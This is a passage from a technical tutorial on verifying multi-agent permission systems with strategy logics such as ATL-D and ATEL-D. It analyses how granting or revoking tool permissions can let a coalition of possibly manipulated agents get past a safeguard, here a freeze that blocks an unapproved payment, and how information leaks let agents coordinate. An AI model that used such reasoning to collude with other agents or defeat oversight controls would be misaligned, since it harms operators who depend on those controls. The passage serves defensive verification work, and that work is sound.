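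The fallback can wrongly confirm that M is able to prevent something. Suppose the firm has two accounts, only one of them approved, and M can freeze one but cannot see which is which. With full information, M can always freeze the unapproved account, so ⟨⟨M⟩⟩ G ¬paid is true, where "paid" means a payment to that account, but the formula is false with M's actual view. The operator therefore has to use M's actual view when checking whether M can prevent a payment, even if the ordinary check is enough to clear P and Q.

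## How granting or revoking a permission changes the verdict

The verdict that P and Q cannot force a payment applies to one table of permissions, and operators keep editing such tables to give agents new tools or remove ones they no longer seem to need. Some of these edits can never make a safe coalition dangerous. This is easy to prove if every agent sees the full state and the edit changes only which actions are available, not the transition table.

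### The direction rule

A state belongs to Pre(A, X) if the coalition A has some combination of actions m that leads into X against every combination n of the outsiders' actions. Each kind of edit changes the available m or the available n:

- Granting an action to a member adds combinations m. The old ones still work, so Pre(A, X) keeps all its states and may gain some.
- Revoking an action from a member removes combinations m, so Pre(A, X) may lose states but cannot gain any.
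- Granting an action to an outsider adds combinations n that m has to withstand, so Pre(A, X) may lose states but cannot gain any.
- Revoking an action from an outsider removes combinations n, so Pre(A, X) keeps all its states and may gain some.

The forcing region changes in the same direction as Pre. If an edit can only remove states from Pre, the backward iteration still starts from the same forbidden states, and its first round adds no state that it did not add before. The second round therefore starts from the same set or a smaller one, and a smaller target is never easier to reach. The same reasoning applies to every later round, so the new region stays inside the old one. If s0 was outside the old region, it is outside the new one too.

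Revoking a permission from a member of coalition A, or granting one to an outsider, therefore cannot change the verdict "A cannot force the outcome". Granting a permission to a member or revoking one from an outsider can change it. An operator can make any number of changes of the first two kinds, because each one preserves the verdict.

Researchers use the half of this rule that concerns outsiders to make large models manageable. *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) presents a method that checks one agent against a simplified version of the rest of the system, which can do more than the original. A strategy that succeeds against the simplified version also succeeds in the original system, because the agent faces fewer possible behaviors there.

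### Removing an excess privilege

Security teams commonly follow the principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the permissions its job requires. Suppose a reviewer reads a year of logs, finds that M has never frozen an account, and revokes its freeze permission as unnecessary. Because M is outside the coalition {P, Q}, this revocation is in an unsafe direction, and P and Q can now force the payment. The reviewer could not have foreseen this from the logs, because the verdict depended on M being able to freeze an account, whether or not it ever did.

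The reviewer may still have had a good reason for the revocation. A manipulated M could freeze the accounts of honest suppliers, and an operator who forbids that outcome would put M in the coalition. For that coalition, the revocation is safe. Whether an edit is safe therefore depends on which coalition and outcome are being checked.

Moving a permission from one agent to another combines a revocation with a grant. If the operator moves "freeze" from M to P, both the revocation and the grant can help {P, Q}, and P can let the payment through by not freezing the account. Moving "register" from P to M cannot help {P, Q}, because a member loses an action and an outsider gains one. But {Q, M} could then force a payment from s0, with M registering the account and Q paying it.

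### When the coalition is not fixed

Operators often don't know which agents might go wrong together, so they may want to rule out every coalition of up to k agents. The direction rule then no longer guarantees that either granting or revoking is safe. If k is at least one but less than the total number of agents, every agent belongs to some of these coalitions and not to others. Granting an agent an action may help the coalitions that include it, and revoking one may help those that don't.

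Both things can happen in the payment deployment. With the freeze in place, no coalition of up to two agents can force a payment from s0. Either of these edits changes that:

- If the operator revokes M's freeze, {P, Q} can force the payment.
- If the operator grants Q the "register" action in s0, {Q, M} can force it. Q registers the account and then pays it, while M waits.

The rule still reduces the number of coalitions to re-check. With ten agents and a limit of three, each agent belongs to 36 of the 120 coalitions to check. Granting that agent a permission can make only those 36 dangerous, while revoking one can make only the other 84 dangerous, so a revocation requires more than twice as many re-checks as a grant.

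When all agents cooperate, no one is outside the coalition, so revoking a permission is always safe, just as deleting a rule is always safe for capability closure. Only a grant can overturn a safe verdict. This does not hold in general when some agents are outside the coalition, and it fails in the payment model.

| Claim that holds before the edit | Safe grants | Safe revocations |
|---|---|---|
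| A cannot force the forbidden outcome | To outsiders | From members of A |
| The outsiders can prevent the forbidden outcome | To outsiders | From members of A |
| No coalition of up to k agents can force it (k at least one, but not all) | None in general | None in general |
| All agents together cannot bring it about | None in general | All |
| A can force an outcome that the operator wants | To members of A | From outsiders |

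The last row is included because a team of agents also has to be able to do its work. In *The Dynamic Turn in Strategy Logics*, Galimullin, Gladyshev and colleagues (2026) describe an upgrade that removes an ability its users wanted. Anna and Brita exchange assets through an atomic swap, a type of smart contract for parties who don't trust each other. Under the original contract, Anna can ensure that the swap eventually goes through once both have deposited their assets. The upgrade lets either of them reject the swap and restore the original situation. Anna then loses her ability because Brita, who is outside the coalition {Anna}, has gained an action that stops the swap.

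The table applies to formulas that name a single coalition. In a nested formula, one agent may be a member in the outer part and an outsider in the inner part. For example, ⟨⟨P⟩⟩ F ⟨⟨Q⟩⟩ F paid is true in s0 if M cannot freeze the account, because P can register it and leave Q able to pay alone. If P gains a "cancel" action in s1 that freezes the account and overrides any payment, Q can no longer force the payment alone, so the nested formula becomes false. If the operator then revokes "cancel" from P, the formula becomes true again, although P is a member of the outer coalition.

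### Writing the change into the formula

An operator who plans an edit wants to know that the system is safe now and will still be safe afterwards. A formula of ordinary ATL can't express this, because it describes one fixed model. Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann (2026), in *I Would If I Could*, therefore introduced ATL with Dynamic Actions (ATL-D). It adds the following to ATL, where B is any set of agents and α is an action:

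| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| [φ : α → B]⁺ ψ | ψ is true after the agents in B gain α in every state where φ is true |
| [φ : α → B]⁻ ψ | ψ is true after the agents in B lose α in every state where φ is true |
| has(a, α) | Agent a can take action α in the current state |

The reviewer's mistake now fits in one formula:

¬⟨⟨P, Q⟩⟩ F paid and [true : freeze → {M}]⁻ ⟨⟨P, Q⟩⟩ F paid

The formula is true in s0 of the original model. P and Q cannot force a payment now, but they could if M lost the freeze in every state. The condition before the colon can be any formula of the logic, so an edit can also apply only to selected states. A pair of brackets can contain several grants or several revocations, which take effect simultaneously, and a formula can apply one edit after another.

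ATL-D keeps the requirement that an agent always has at least one action. If a revocation would take away everything an agent can do in some state, the agent keeps all its actions there. This can produce surprising results. Suppose the operator wants to suspend Q and tries to revoke both of its actions in s1:

| Revocations | What Q can do in s1 afterwards |
|---|---|
| "pay" and "wait" at once | pay, wait |
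| "pay", then "wait" | wait |
| "wait", then "pay" | pay |

In the last case Q can only pay, so if M cannot freeze the account, P can force the payment alone by registering it. The operator should revoke only "pay" and keep "wait".

Galimullin and colleagues illustrate the logic with two robots that carry an oxygen tank to Bob, a man with a respiratory disorder. Bob's room, the salon and a balcony form a circle. The robots start in the salon, and the tank moves only if both push in the same direction. Robot 1 can go left or right, but robot 2 can only go left. Together they can reach Bob in two steps by moving left across the balcony, but not in one. Granting robot 2 the action "right" lets them reach him in one step.

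The balcony is warm and oxygen tanks should stay out of the heat, so a second edit revokes "left" from robot 1 everywhere except in Bob's room. After both edits, the robots cannot take the tank onto the balcony before it has been in Bob's room. They can still fail to deliver it, because the tank stays in the salon as long as robot 2 pushes left and robot 1 pushes right.

### What a tool would do if an agent had it

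The program can evaluate a grant only if the model specifies what the new action would do. The transition table in the original payment model has rows only for actions that the agents can already take. It has no row in which Q registers an account, so it can't be used to check whether giving Q that tool would be safe. In ATL-D, the transition table covers every combination of the actions in the system, including those currently unavailable, so a grant enables existing rows and a revocation disables them.

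The payment model has four actions and three agents, so each state has 64 combinations, and the full table would have 256 rows instead of eight. An ordered list of conditions can keep this short, with an entry such as "if anyone registers in s0, go to s1". But the modeller has to decide what happens in cases that never came up before, such as P and Q both trying to pay, or P trying to pay an account that doesn't exist yet.

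The unavailable rows are also why ATL-D can express things that ATL cannot. Suppose two firms' agents have the same permissions and behave identically today, but if Q called the registration tool, the first firm's system would create the account and the second's would ignore the call. No ATL formula can distinguish the firms, because Q doesn't have permission to call the tool at either. ATL-D allows formulas that first grant Q that permission, and these can distinguish them. Galimullin and colleagues use a similar pair of models, with one agent and two actions, to prove that ATL-D is strictly more expressive than ATL.

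They leave grants of new actions, which the model does not yet contain, to future research. When a vendor releases a new tool, the operator therefore has to add it to the model before checking whether an agent can safely have the tool. If the modeller doesn't know that the tool also uploads files, the check will approve the grant using a model that omits the uploads.

### Searching for a safe set of changes

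To check a planned edit, the program changes the table of available actions and runs the ordinary model-checking algorithm on the result. A formula may contain several edits, but the number of different models it produces is at most the length of the formula. Model checking for ATL-D is P-complete, as it is for ATL, so it takes polynomial time.

Finding an edit that achieves a given goal is harder than checking a proposed one. In the bounded version of the problem, a program is given a model, a state, a goal formula and a number n, and must decide whether some sequence of grants and revocations of total length at most n makes the goal true. The limit keeps the changes small, because operators seldom want to rebuild a working system. Galimullin and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete, even if the program may use only grants or only revocations. A program can verify a proposed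 sequence quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case.

The goal has to include what the agents must still be able to do. If the operator asks only for ¬⟨⟨P, Q⟩⟩ F paid, the program may propose revoking "pay" from Q, which stops all payments. It would be better to add a second, approved account to the model and also require that the agents can pay that account.

The direction rule makes the search unnecessary when the operator's only goal is to prevent P and Q from forcing the payment and there is no limit on the number of changes. The operator's best option is then to revoke every action except "wait" from P and Q, and grant M every action it could have. If P and Q can still force the payment after that, no other set of permissions will stop them.

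The opposite extreme is more useful to check in practice, where the operator's model gives P and Q every permission they might ever receive and gives M only those it will never lose. If P and Q cannot force the payment even then, they cannot force it under any set of permissions in between. In the payment deployment, this check rules out a forced payment if M never loses the permission to freeze the account, because M could still do so in time even if P and Q both had the tools for registering and paying. The operator could then reassign those two tools between P and Q without re-checking {P, Q}, though {Q, M} and {P, M} would need their own checks.

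For richer kinds of updates, a program may be able to establish that a suitable change exists without producing it. *The Dynamic Turn in Strategy Logics* discusses this problem using logics that describe how announcements change what agents know. In these logics, a program can establish that a suitable announcement exists by going through the possible resulting models, but the formula for that announcement is usually exponentially long. The ATL-D search avoids the problem because it looks for an explicit sequence of edits. Galimullin, Gladyshev and colleagues list developing software for such logics as an open challenge. For now, an operator can edit the permissions by hand in a tool such as MCMAS and run the check again.

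### When a change tells an agent something

The direction rule can fail if agents see only part of the state. An agent knows which actions it has, so if a permission depends on a hidden fact, gaining or losing that permission reveals the fact to the agent.

This happens in the hidden-block model without messages, where P and Q cannot force a payment because Q cannot tell which channel M has blocked. Now the operator revokes Q's "wait" action in b1 only:

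| State | Closed channel | Q's actions before | Q's actions after | Payment that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b1 | 1 | pay through 1, pay through 2, wait | pay through 1, pay through 2 | Through 2 |
| b2 | 2 | pay through 1, pay through 2, wait | pay through 1, pay through 2, wait | Through 1 |

Q can now tell the two states apart by checking whether it can wait. P registers the account, M blocks a channel, and Q pays through the open one. P and Q can therefore force the payment from s0, even though the only change was that one of them lost an action the attack doesn't use.

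With full information, any strategy Q can follow after a revocation was already available before it. Here the revocation gave Q a new strategy, because "pay through 2 in b1 and through 1 in b2" was not uniform until Q could tell the two states apart. If the operator had revoked "wait" in both b1 and b2, Q would have learned nothing. The direction rule still holds for agents with partial views as long as the edit does not change which states each agent can tell apart.

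In the same paper as ATL-D, Galimullin and colleagues present ATEL-D, an extension that tracks what agents learn. An edit in ATEL-D has the form φ : α → B, C. The agents in B gain or lose action α wherever φ is true, and every agent in B or C finds out whether φ is true. The program represents this by cutting the link between two states that an informed agent could not tell apart if φ is true in one and false in the other. If C is empty, only the agents whose actions change are informed. If C contains everybody, the change is public. If B is empty, no permission changes and the edit is only an announcement.

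A grant to an outsider can also leak information in this way. Suppose the operator gives M a harmless "write to log" action in b1 only, and the system notifies Q. The new action doesn't stop a payment, but Q now knows that channel 1 is closed whenever the notice applies and that channel 2 is closed otherwise. P and Q can then force the payment. An operator should therefore check who receives notices of permission changes as well as who receives the permissions.

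The robots show how much the condition matters. In this version, robot 2 has a temperature sensor, so it recognises the warm balcony but cannot tell the salon from Bob's room. Robot 1 measures the strength of the Wi-Fi signal, so it recognises Bob's room but cannot tell the salon from the balcony. A plan counts only if it works from every location that the robots consider possible. They are in the salon and want to reach Bob in one step:

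| Where robot 2 gains "right" | Who learns the condition | Can they reach Bob in one step? |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | Both robots | No, because the condition reveals nothing about their location |
| Everywhere except Bob's room | Robot 2 | No, because robot 1 still cannot rule out the balcony |
| Only in the salon | Both robots | Yes |

The most restricted of these grants is the only one that works, because it tells both robots where they are.

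In ATEL-D, agents learn whether the edit's condition holds even if the edit has no other effect. Suppose the operator tried to revoke all of Q's actions in b1. The attempt would fail because an agent must keep at least one action, but Q would still learn whether channel 1 was closed. Galimullin and colleagues also describe an alternative definition under which agents infer only what they can from the actions they have. The modeller should choose the definition that matches what the agents can see. Checking ATEL-D formulas is Δ₂ᴾ-complete, the same worst-case complexity as for ATL with uniform strategies and no memory.

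An operator who cleared P and Q with the full-information check doesn't need to worry about leaks, because that check already assumes the coalition sees everything. A notice or a change in an agent's tools therefore gives the coalition no new information, and the direction rule applies without qualification. Leaks are a risk when the operator cleared a coalition because of what its members cannot see, as in the hidden-block model.

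### Social laws

Computer scientists have studied restrictions on agents' actions for decades as "social laws". In 1995, Shoham and Tennenholtz examined how to design such laws in advance for societies of artificial agents, and showed that deciding whether a satisfactory law exists is NP-complete. Van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge applied the idea to ATL in 2007. In their framework, a social law consists of a goal and a constraint, which lists the states where each agent may not take a given action. The law is effective if the goal holds in every state reachable while all agents obey the constraint. In the payment model, a law that forbids P from registering the account in s0 is effective for the goal "not paid".

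Galimullin and colleagues prove that ATL-D can express whether such a law is effective. A constraint may list individual states, but ATL-D revokes actions wherever a formula is true, so the translation first gives every state its own label. Unlike these laws, ATL-D can also grant actions.

A law can also depend on what other agents can do. *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2024) allows any ATL formula to serve as the condition for permitting an action. An operator could write a law that P may register the account only where ⟨⟨M⟩⟩ G ¬paid is true, meaning that M can prevent a payment. The condition is true in s0 while M has the freeze, so P may register the account. Removing the freeze makes the condition false, so P may only wait and no payment can happen from s0. Under this law, the reviewer who removed M's freeze would also have blocked the registration.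 The law would not have helped with an account already registered, since Q could still pay it.

Galimullin and Kuijer also define ways to combine laws. One law may apply after another has already changed the model, or an action may be allowed only if both laws permit it. Checking the effect of given laws is P-complete. Finding laws that achieve a goal is still NP-complete, even though the conditions are more general than Shoham and Tennenholtz's, and even if the program has to find several laws at once.

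All these results treat a forbidden action as one that the agent cannot take. If the operator only instructs P not to register unapproved accounts, P still has the tool, so the model should still include the action. The instruction counts as a revocation only when software enforces it.

### Changes to the game itself

The verdict can change even when nobody's permissions do. Suppose the firm upgrades its payment system so that a payment goes through even if M freezes the account in the same step. One row of the transition table now leads to s2 instead of s3. The agents have the same actions as before, but M's freeze comes too late whenever Q pays at once, so P and Q can force the payment from s0. The direction rule doesn't cover this edit because it assumes a fixed transition table.

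*Changing the Rules of the Game* (Galimullin, Gladyshev and colleagues, 2025) develops a logic for changes of this kind. Its basic operations change the labels of states, redirect transitions and add new states, and an operator can combine them into larger updates. The payment upgrade would be a single redirection. Every agent always has every action in this logic, so an update cannot grant or revoke one, but a modeller could imitate a revocation by making the action lead wherever waiting would lead. Checking a given update is P-complete and searching for one of bounded size is NP-complete, so the complexity is similar to that of ATL-D.

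An operator can also compare the old and new models directly. *Alternating refinement relations* (1998) defines alternating simulation, a relation between two models that depends on which agents are in the coalition. If the old model simulates the new one for P and Q, they can force only what they could already force in the old model. A program can test for this relation in polynomial time. The test would fail after the payment upgrade, because paying in s1 now guarantees s2, which P and Q could not guarantee from s1 before.

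In all of these cases, someone outside the model makes the change before the agents start. *On Angels and Demons* (Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann, 2026) studies games in which the players themselves add or remove transitions during play.

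## Re-checking a permission change without starting over

The direction rule clears some edits without any computation, but granting an action to a coalition member or revoking one from an outsider still requires a check. Repeating the whole check after each such edit is often wasteful in a large model, because the edit may affect only a few states. If the operator keeps the right information from the first check, a program can test just those states.

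### What to keep from the first check

After a "cannot force" verdict, the operator should store the set of states outside the forcing region. This set is a trap, meaning that the outsiders can always keep the coalition inside it. With m and n standing for the coalition's and the outsiders' combinations of actions as before, a set T is a trap for the coalition if

for every s in T and every m, there is an n such that o(s, m, n) is in T

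If T contains s0 and no forbidden state, the coalition cannot force the forbidden outcome from s0, because for every strategy its members choose, at least one run stays in T forever.

In the payment model with the freeze, the trap for {P, Q} is {s0, s1, s3}:

| State | What P and Q do | M's reply | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | P registers | wait | s1 |
| s0 | Both wait | wait | s0 |
| s1 | Q pays | freeze | s3 |
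| s1 | Both wait | wait | s1 |
| s3 | Both wait | wait | s3 |

Traps are a standard tool for turn-based games. *Improved Set-based Symbolic Algorithms for Parity Games* (2017) notes that in these games the states outside a forcing region always form a trap. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) lists two consequences of a trap. The first is that one player cannot force any state outside it, and the second is that the opponent has a strategy that keeps the game inside. Only the first carries over to agents that act simultaneously. In the two-channel game, {s0, s1, s3} is a trap because M can block either channel, but M would have to know Q's choice to block the right one.

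To preserve the verdict that M can prevent a payment, the operator therefore needs a stronger trap, in which a single n works against every m. The payment model has one, since M can freeze the account in s1 whatever P and Q do. If the program stores that n for each state in the trap, it also has a complete defence for M, which only needs to choose actions that keep the system in the trap. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) describes the same construction for turn-based games.

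Storing a trap takes one bit per state. For a model with a million states, the traps for all 120 coalitions of three agents out of ten would take up 15 megabytes, and they also cover the smaller coalitions.

### Testing only the changed states

Suppose an edit changes which actions are available and leaves the transition table alone. A state whose available actions stay the same still meets the trap condition, so the program has to test only the trap states where something changed:

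```
recheck(A, T, changed):
    for each state s that is in both T and changed:
        for each combination m of A's actions in s:
            if o(s, m, n) is outside T for every combination n
               of the outsiders' actions in s:
                return "test failed in s"
    return "A still cannot force the outcome"
```

If every changed state passes, T is also a trap in the new model, and the old verdict stands. The time the check takes depends on the number of changed states and the actions available in them, not on the size of the rest of the model.

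As a first example, the operator lets P pay in s1, so that P can stand in for Q. The model needs new rows for this action, in which P's payment works like Q's and a freeze still takes precedence. Only s1 has changed. There, P can now pay while Q waits, or both can pay. M can answer either with a freeze, which leads to s3, inside the trap. P and Q still cannot force a payment, and the program had to test only one state.

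The same edit makes the coalition of P and M dangerous. Their old trap was also {s0, s1, s3}, but now P can pay in s1 while M waits, and Q cannot stop the payment. The test fails, and a rerun confirms that P and M can force a payment from s0. The operator therefore has to test the trap of every coalition that the edit might help.

As a second example, suppose the operator revokes M's freeze. Again, only s1 changes. If Q pays there, M can only wait, so the run goes to s2, outside the trap. The test for {P, Q} fails, so the operator runs the full check again. It confirms that P and Q can now force a payment.

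### What a failed test means

A failed test proves that the coalition can force its way out of the old trap. It doesn't prove that the coalition can force a payment from s0, for two reasons.

First, the outsiders may be able to keep the coalition away from the state that failed. Suppose M could also reject registrations in s0, which would leave the account unregistered. After M loses the freeze permission, s1 fails the test as before, but M can reject every registration, so s0 is a trap by itself. P and Q can force a payment from s1 but not from s0.

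Second, one edit may help the coalition in one place and hurt it in another. Suppose a payment takes two steps. Q submits it in s1, where M can freeze the account, and then confirms it in a later state where nobody can intervene. That later state is in the forcing region, so it lies outside the trap. Now the operator makes a single edit that revokes both M's power to freeze the account and Q's power to confirm the payment. The test fails in s1 because Q can submit the payment and leave the trap, even though Q can never confirm it and so no payment can happen.

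If every change in the edit can only help the coalition, the old forcing region stays inside the new one, so the backward iteration can continue from where it stopped instead of restarting from the forbidden states.

When an operator revokes a permission to stop an attack, the region may shrink, so the operator needs the opposite kind of update. A program can store the number of the round in which each state joined the region. After the revocation, it checks whether the coalition can still force a move from each affected state to one with a lower number. If not, it raises the state's number and checks the states that relied on it. A state leaves the region once its number is higher than any possible round. *An O(n^2) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games* (2011) uses a method of this kind for turn-based games in which a player must reach the goal again and again, and updates the stored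 solution after each deletion instead of recomputing it.

### Edits that make the stored model out of date

The local test assumes that the model still describes the system. Three common changes break this assumption, and someone has to update the model before a program can test anything:

| Change | What the modeller must update | When the old trap still holds |
|---|---|---|
| A tool behaves differently | The next states in the affected rows | If every trap state with an altered row passes the test |
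| A new tool arrives | Its actions and rows, and any new states or labels | If the new actions never let the coalition force its way out of the trap |
| A new agent joins | Every row, which now needs an action for that agent | If the trap states where the agent can act pass the test |

The payment upgrade that lets a payment overtake a freeze is an example of the first kind. The upgrade doesn't change anyone's available actions, so a program that looked only for changed permissions would test nothing and wrongly keep the old verdict. If it also looked for changed rows, it would test s1 and find the failure.

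A new agent is easier to handle if the modeller first adds it with only a "wait" action that has no effect. This gives no coalition any new power, and each of the agent's real permissions is then an ordinary grant. But the operator also has more coalitions to consider. If an eleventh agent joins a team of ten and coalitions are limited to three agents, there are 45 new coalitions of three.

A new tool may also create states that the old model didn't have, such as "partly refunded". The old trap contains none of them, so a move to a harmless new state can fail the test. The modeller can add the harmless states to the trap and test again. But if a vendor changes a tool without telling the operator, the program has no changed row to test.

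### Comparing the old and new models

A trap preserves a single verdict about one coalition and one forbidden outcome. Alternating simulation can carry many verdicts from an old model to a new one. Alur, Henzinger, Kupferman and Vardi introduced it in *Alternating refinement relations*.

Chatterjee, Chaubal and Kamath (2012), in *Faster Algorithms for Alternating Refinement Relations*, give a definition that includes available actions. In the terms used here, the old model simulates the new one for a coalition if some relation pairs their starting states and satisfies two conditions for every pair, where s is a state of the new model and s′ a state of the old one:

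1. s and s′ have the same labels.
2. For every coalition move m in s, there is a coalition move m′ in s′ such that for every outsider reply n′ in s′, there is an outsider reply n in s that leads to another pair.

The second condition lets the coalition copy a strategy from the new model in the old one. Suppose P and Q could force a payment in the new model. In the old model, they could play the matching m′ at each step. Whatever M replied, some reply in the new model would lead to the paired state. The run in the old model would therefore match a run of the winning strategy, so it would also reach a state labelled "paid". So if P and Q could not force a payment in the old model, they cannot force one in the new model.

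The same argument works for every ATL\* formula in which "not" applies only to labels and all coalition brackets name the same coalition. If such a formula is true in the new model, it is true in the old one. Zhang and Pang (2010), in *On Probabilistic Alternating Simulations*, report that the 1998 work also proved the converse, that the old model simulates the new one if every such formula true in the new model is true in the old one.

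If the old model simulates the new one for {P, Q}, the verdicts carry over as follows:

| Formula | What the simulation guarantees |
|---|---|
| ⟨⟨P, Q⟩⟩ F paid | If false before the edit, false after it |
| ⟨⟨P, Q⟩⟩ G ¬registered | If false before the edit, false after it |
| ⟨⟨M⟩⟩ G ¬paid | Nothing, because it names a different coalition |
| ⟨⟨P⟩⟩ F ⟨⟨Q⟩⟩ F paid | Nothing, because it names two different coalitions |

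When the operator wants to preserve an ability, the simulation has to run the other way, with the new model imitating the old one. For example, to keep the verdict that M can prevent a payment, the new model has to simulate the old one for {M}. Formulas with nested brackets for different coalitions need a more elaborate relation, such as the one de Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan define for turn-based games in *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games*.

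After a permission edit, the natural first attempt is to pair each state with itself. This works for {P, Q} when the operator lets P pay in s1. A payment by P leads to s2 or s3, depending on M, and Q could already achieve exactly that. The edit therefore gives P and Q another action, but together they can't force any outcome they couldn't force before.

However, P alone has gained a power. Before the edit, the account could stay in s1 if Q and M both waited. Now P can pay and so force the account to be either paid or frozen in the next step. The simulation for {P} therefore fails, although P still cannot force a payment by itself. This doesn't matter to an operator who forbids only payments, but it might matter to one who also wants to prevent unnecessary freezes.

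Alternating simulation doesn't depend on the names of actions or on individual rows. Galimullin and colleagues give an example in which two agents can move from one state to another by choosing the same action in one model and different actions in the other. A program that looked for changed rows would have to test the first state. But swapping the names of one agent's two actions turns one rule into the other, so the agents have the same powers in both models.

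Finding a suitable relation can be slow. With n states and m transitions, the 1998 algorithm takes time proportional to (n × m)², and Chatterjee and colleagues reduce this to m². An ordinary ATL check takes time proportional to m for a formula of fixed length, so rerunning it is faster if the operator has only a few questions. The simulation is worthwhile if the operator has many questions. It is also worthwhile if pairing each state with itself works, because the program then has to compare only the changed states.

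These results assume full information. In *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities*, Belardinelli, Condurache and colleagues (2022) define a version of bisimulation for agents with private information and no memory beyond their current state, covering both objective and subjective ability. Their earlier conference paper used a weaker relation, which they later found did not preserve even ordinary ATL formulas. An operator whose verdict depends on what P and Q cannot see should therefore not reuse the full-information definition unchanged.

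### Permissions that agents use up

Many real permissions have a limit, such as one deletion or five messages. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for such permissions and a mediator that enforces it. The mediator is an ordinary program that sits between the agents and their tools and allows or refuses each call. Its core is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs.

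The mediator keeps two ledgers, one for what the user permits and one for what the application permits. Each ledger is an ordered list of permissions with a count of how often the agent has used each one. For each call, the mediator goes down the list and counts the call against the first permission that matches and has uses left. A call needs such a permission in both ledgers. An allowed call counts as a use even if the tool then fails.

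Under these rules, widening a permission can stop a legitimate workflow. Suppose a task is to delete objects A and B once each. The first permission allows one deletion of B, and the second allows one deletion of A. The operator then widens the first permission to cover either object:

| Calls | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Delete A, then B | Allows both | Refuses B, because deleting A used up the first permission |
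| Delete B, then A | Allows both | Allows both |
| Delete A, then A again | Refuses the second | Allows both, charging a different permission each time |

The permission the operator added broke one workflow and made a forbidden one possible. The obvious tests would miss this because each deletion is allowed on its own, and a trial run that happens to delete B first succeeds.

A smarter way to choose which permission a call counts against would help here, but not in every case. Suppose one permission covers a single deletion of A or B, and another covers a single deletion of A or C. After the agent deletes A, the mediator has to count the deletion against one of them. If it picks the first, the agent can no longer delete B, and if it picks the second, the agent can no longer delete C. The right choice depends on a call the agent has not made yet. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues credit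 this result to Barth and Mitchell, who studied the same problem in digital-rights licences in 2006.

This is consistent with the direction rule, which assumes a fixed transition table. In a game model of the mediator, each state would include the counts in the ledgers. Widening the first permission changes which count goes up when the agent deletes A, so the same call now leads to a different state. For the local test, this counts as both a grant and a change in a tool's behaviour.

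### How Agenra certifies a revision

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues distinguish two properties of a revised policy, preservation and safety. A revised policy satisfies preservation if it still allows every sequence of calls the old policy allowed, given the same tool results, and it satisfies safety if it allows no forbidden effect. Agenra's certificates establish preservation, but the operator has to check safety separately.

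A certificate is a simulation between the old and new ledgers. It pairs old counts with new counts, starting with the unused ledgers. For each pair, whenever the old ledger allows a call, the new one must also allow it, and the resulting counts must form another pair. The new ledger then allows every old workflow, however long. In the deletion example, no such simulation exists because after the agent deletes A, the old ledger still allows it to delete B, but the new one does not.

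Three kinds of revision always have a simulation: raising a limit, adding a permission at the end of the list, and swapping two neighbouring permissions that never match the same call. When a limit is raised, the new ledger counts each call against either the same permission as the old ledger or an earlier one that had no uses left in the old ledger, so no permission ends up with fewer uses left than in the old ledger. For other revisions with finite limits, a Python program proposes a relation and Lean checks it.

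The researchers wrote 51 revisions to test this, including all 24 orderings of a policy with four permissions. A separate program that explored every allowed sequence found that 21 of the revisions preserved all workflows. Agenra certified all 21 and none of the other 30. The three standard kinds of revision accounted for 16 of the certificates, and the other five needed a proposed relation. Checking a revision took about a tenth of a second in timing tests. Because the researchers wrote the revisions, these results don't indicate how often Agenra could certify the changes that real operators make. A failed certificate is inconclusive, like a failed trap test.

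Agenra also certified a real change to Dyad, an open-source tool for building apps. Dyad's developers had raised an agent's limit from five free messages to ten. The certificate covers only successful messages within one time window, because the model leaves out Dyad's refunds for failed messages and its resets of the limit over time.

In another test, an agent must send the public parts of a private report to Alice, at most once. Raising the limit on address lookups from one to two preserves every workflow and lets the agent confirm Alice's address. Raising the limit on sending also preserves every workflow, so Agenra certifies it. But the agent can then break the rule by sending the report twice if a reviewer approves both messages.

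To find such violations, Agenra searches all sequences of calls and approvals up to a chosen length. With the original limit, it found no violation in sequences of up to eight events. That search took 154 seconds and more than 12 million steps, compared with 0.8 seconds and 66,575 steps for six events. With the higher limit, it found the second message. Such a search is practical only for short workflows, whereas a preservation certificate covers workflows of any length.

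The certificates depend on several assumptions:

- The task starts with unused ledgers, and each call finishes before the next begins.
- Tools and human reviewers respond in the same way under both policies.
- Every relevant call goes through the mediator, and the agent cannot tamper with it.
- Each tool has only the effects that its declaration lists.
- The Python code that translates policies and passes on calls works correctly.

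Even if they all hold, Agenra certifies the policy of one mediator, not the powers of a coalition. If the operator raised the number of payments that Q may make, the certificate would be the same whether or not M could freeze the account, but P and Q can force a payment only if M can't freeze it. The operator has to include the ledger's counts in the states of the game model to find out what P and Q can force under a policy with limits. Ten permissions that each allow one use multiply the number of states by up to 1,024.

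## Permissions that change while the agents are working

In the edits so far, an operator changed the permissions between runs. Agents can also change permissions while they work, by delegating a task together with the access it needs, approving another agent's request, or editing a settings file. These changes are moves in the game. ATL-D doesn't cover them because its updates come from outside the game, so the modeller has to make the current permissions part of the state.

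### Permissions as part of the state

Suppose P can change a setting in s0 that switches off M's power to freeze the account. A model that records only the account's status can't represent this, because M has the freeze in s1 however the run got there. The check would still find that P and Q cannot force a payment. An accurate model needs a second copy of s0 and s1 for when the freeze is off:

| State | Account | M's freeze | Moves |
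|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | Unregistered | On | P registers (to s1), switches off the freeze (to s0′) or waits |
| s0′ | Unregistered | Off | P registers (to s1′) or waits |
| s1 | Registered | On | Q pays or waits, M freezes or waits |
| s1′ | Registered | Off | Q pays (to s2) or waits |

The backward iteration now adds s1′, s0′ and s0 to the forcing region. P switches off the freeze and registers the account, then Q pays. State s1 stays outside the region because M can still freeze the account there.

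The operator could require M to approve the change of setting. P and Q then cannot force the payment from s0, because M can refuse. But if M approves the change even once, by mistake or because someone has manipulated it, the run reaches s0′, from which P and Q can force the payment.

The direction rule still applies to the powers that agents start with. Giving P the power to change the setting is a grant to a coalition member, so it requires a re-check. When P uses that power during a run, the run only moves to another state of the same model, and the verdict for s0 already covers that move.

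Each permission that agents can switch on or off may double the number of states. Three agents with four such permissions each have 4,096 possible permission tables.

### Checking policies in which permissions govern permissions

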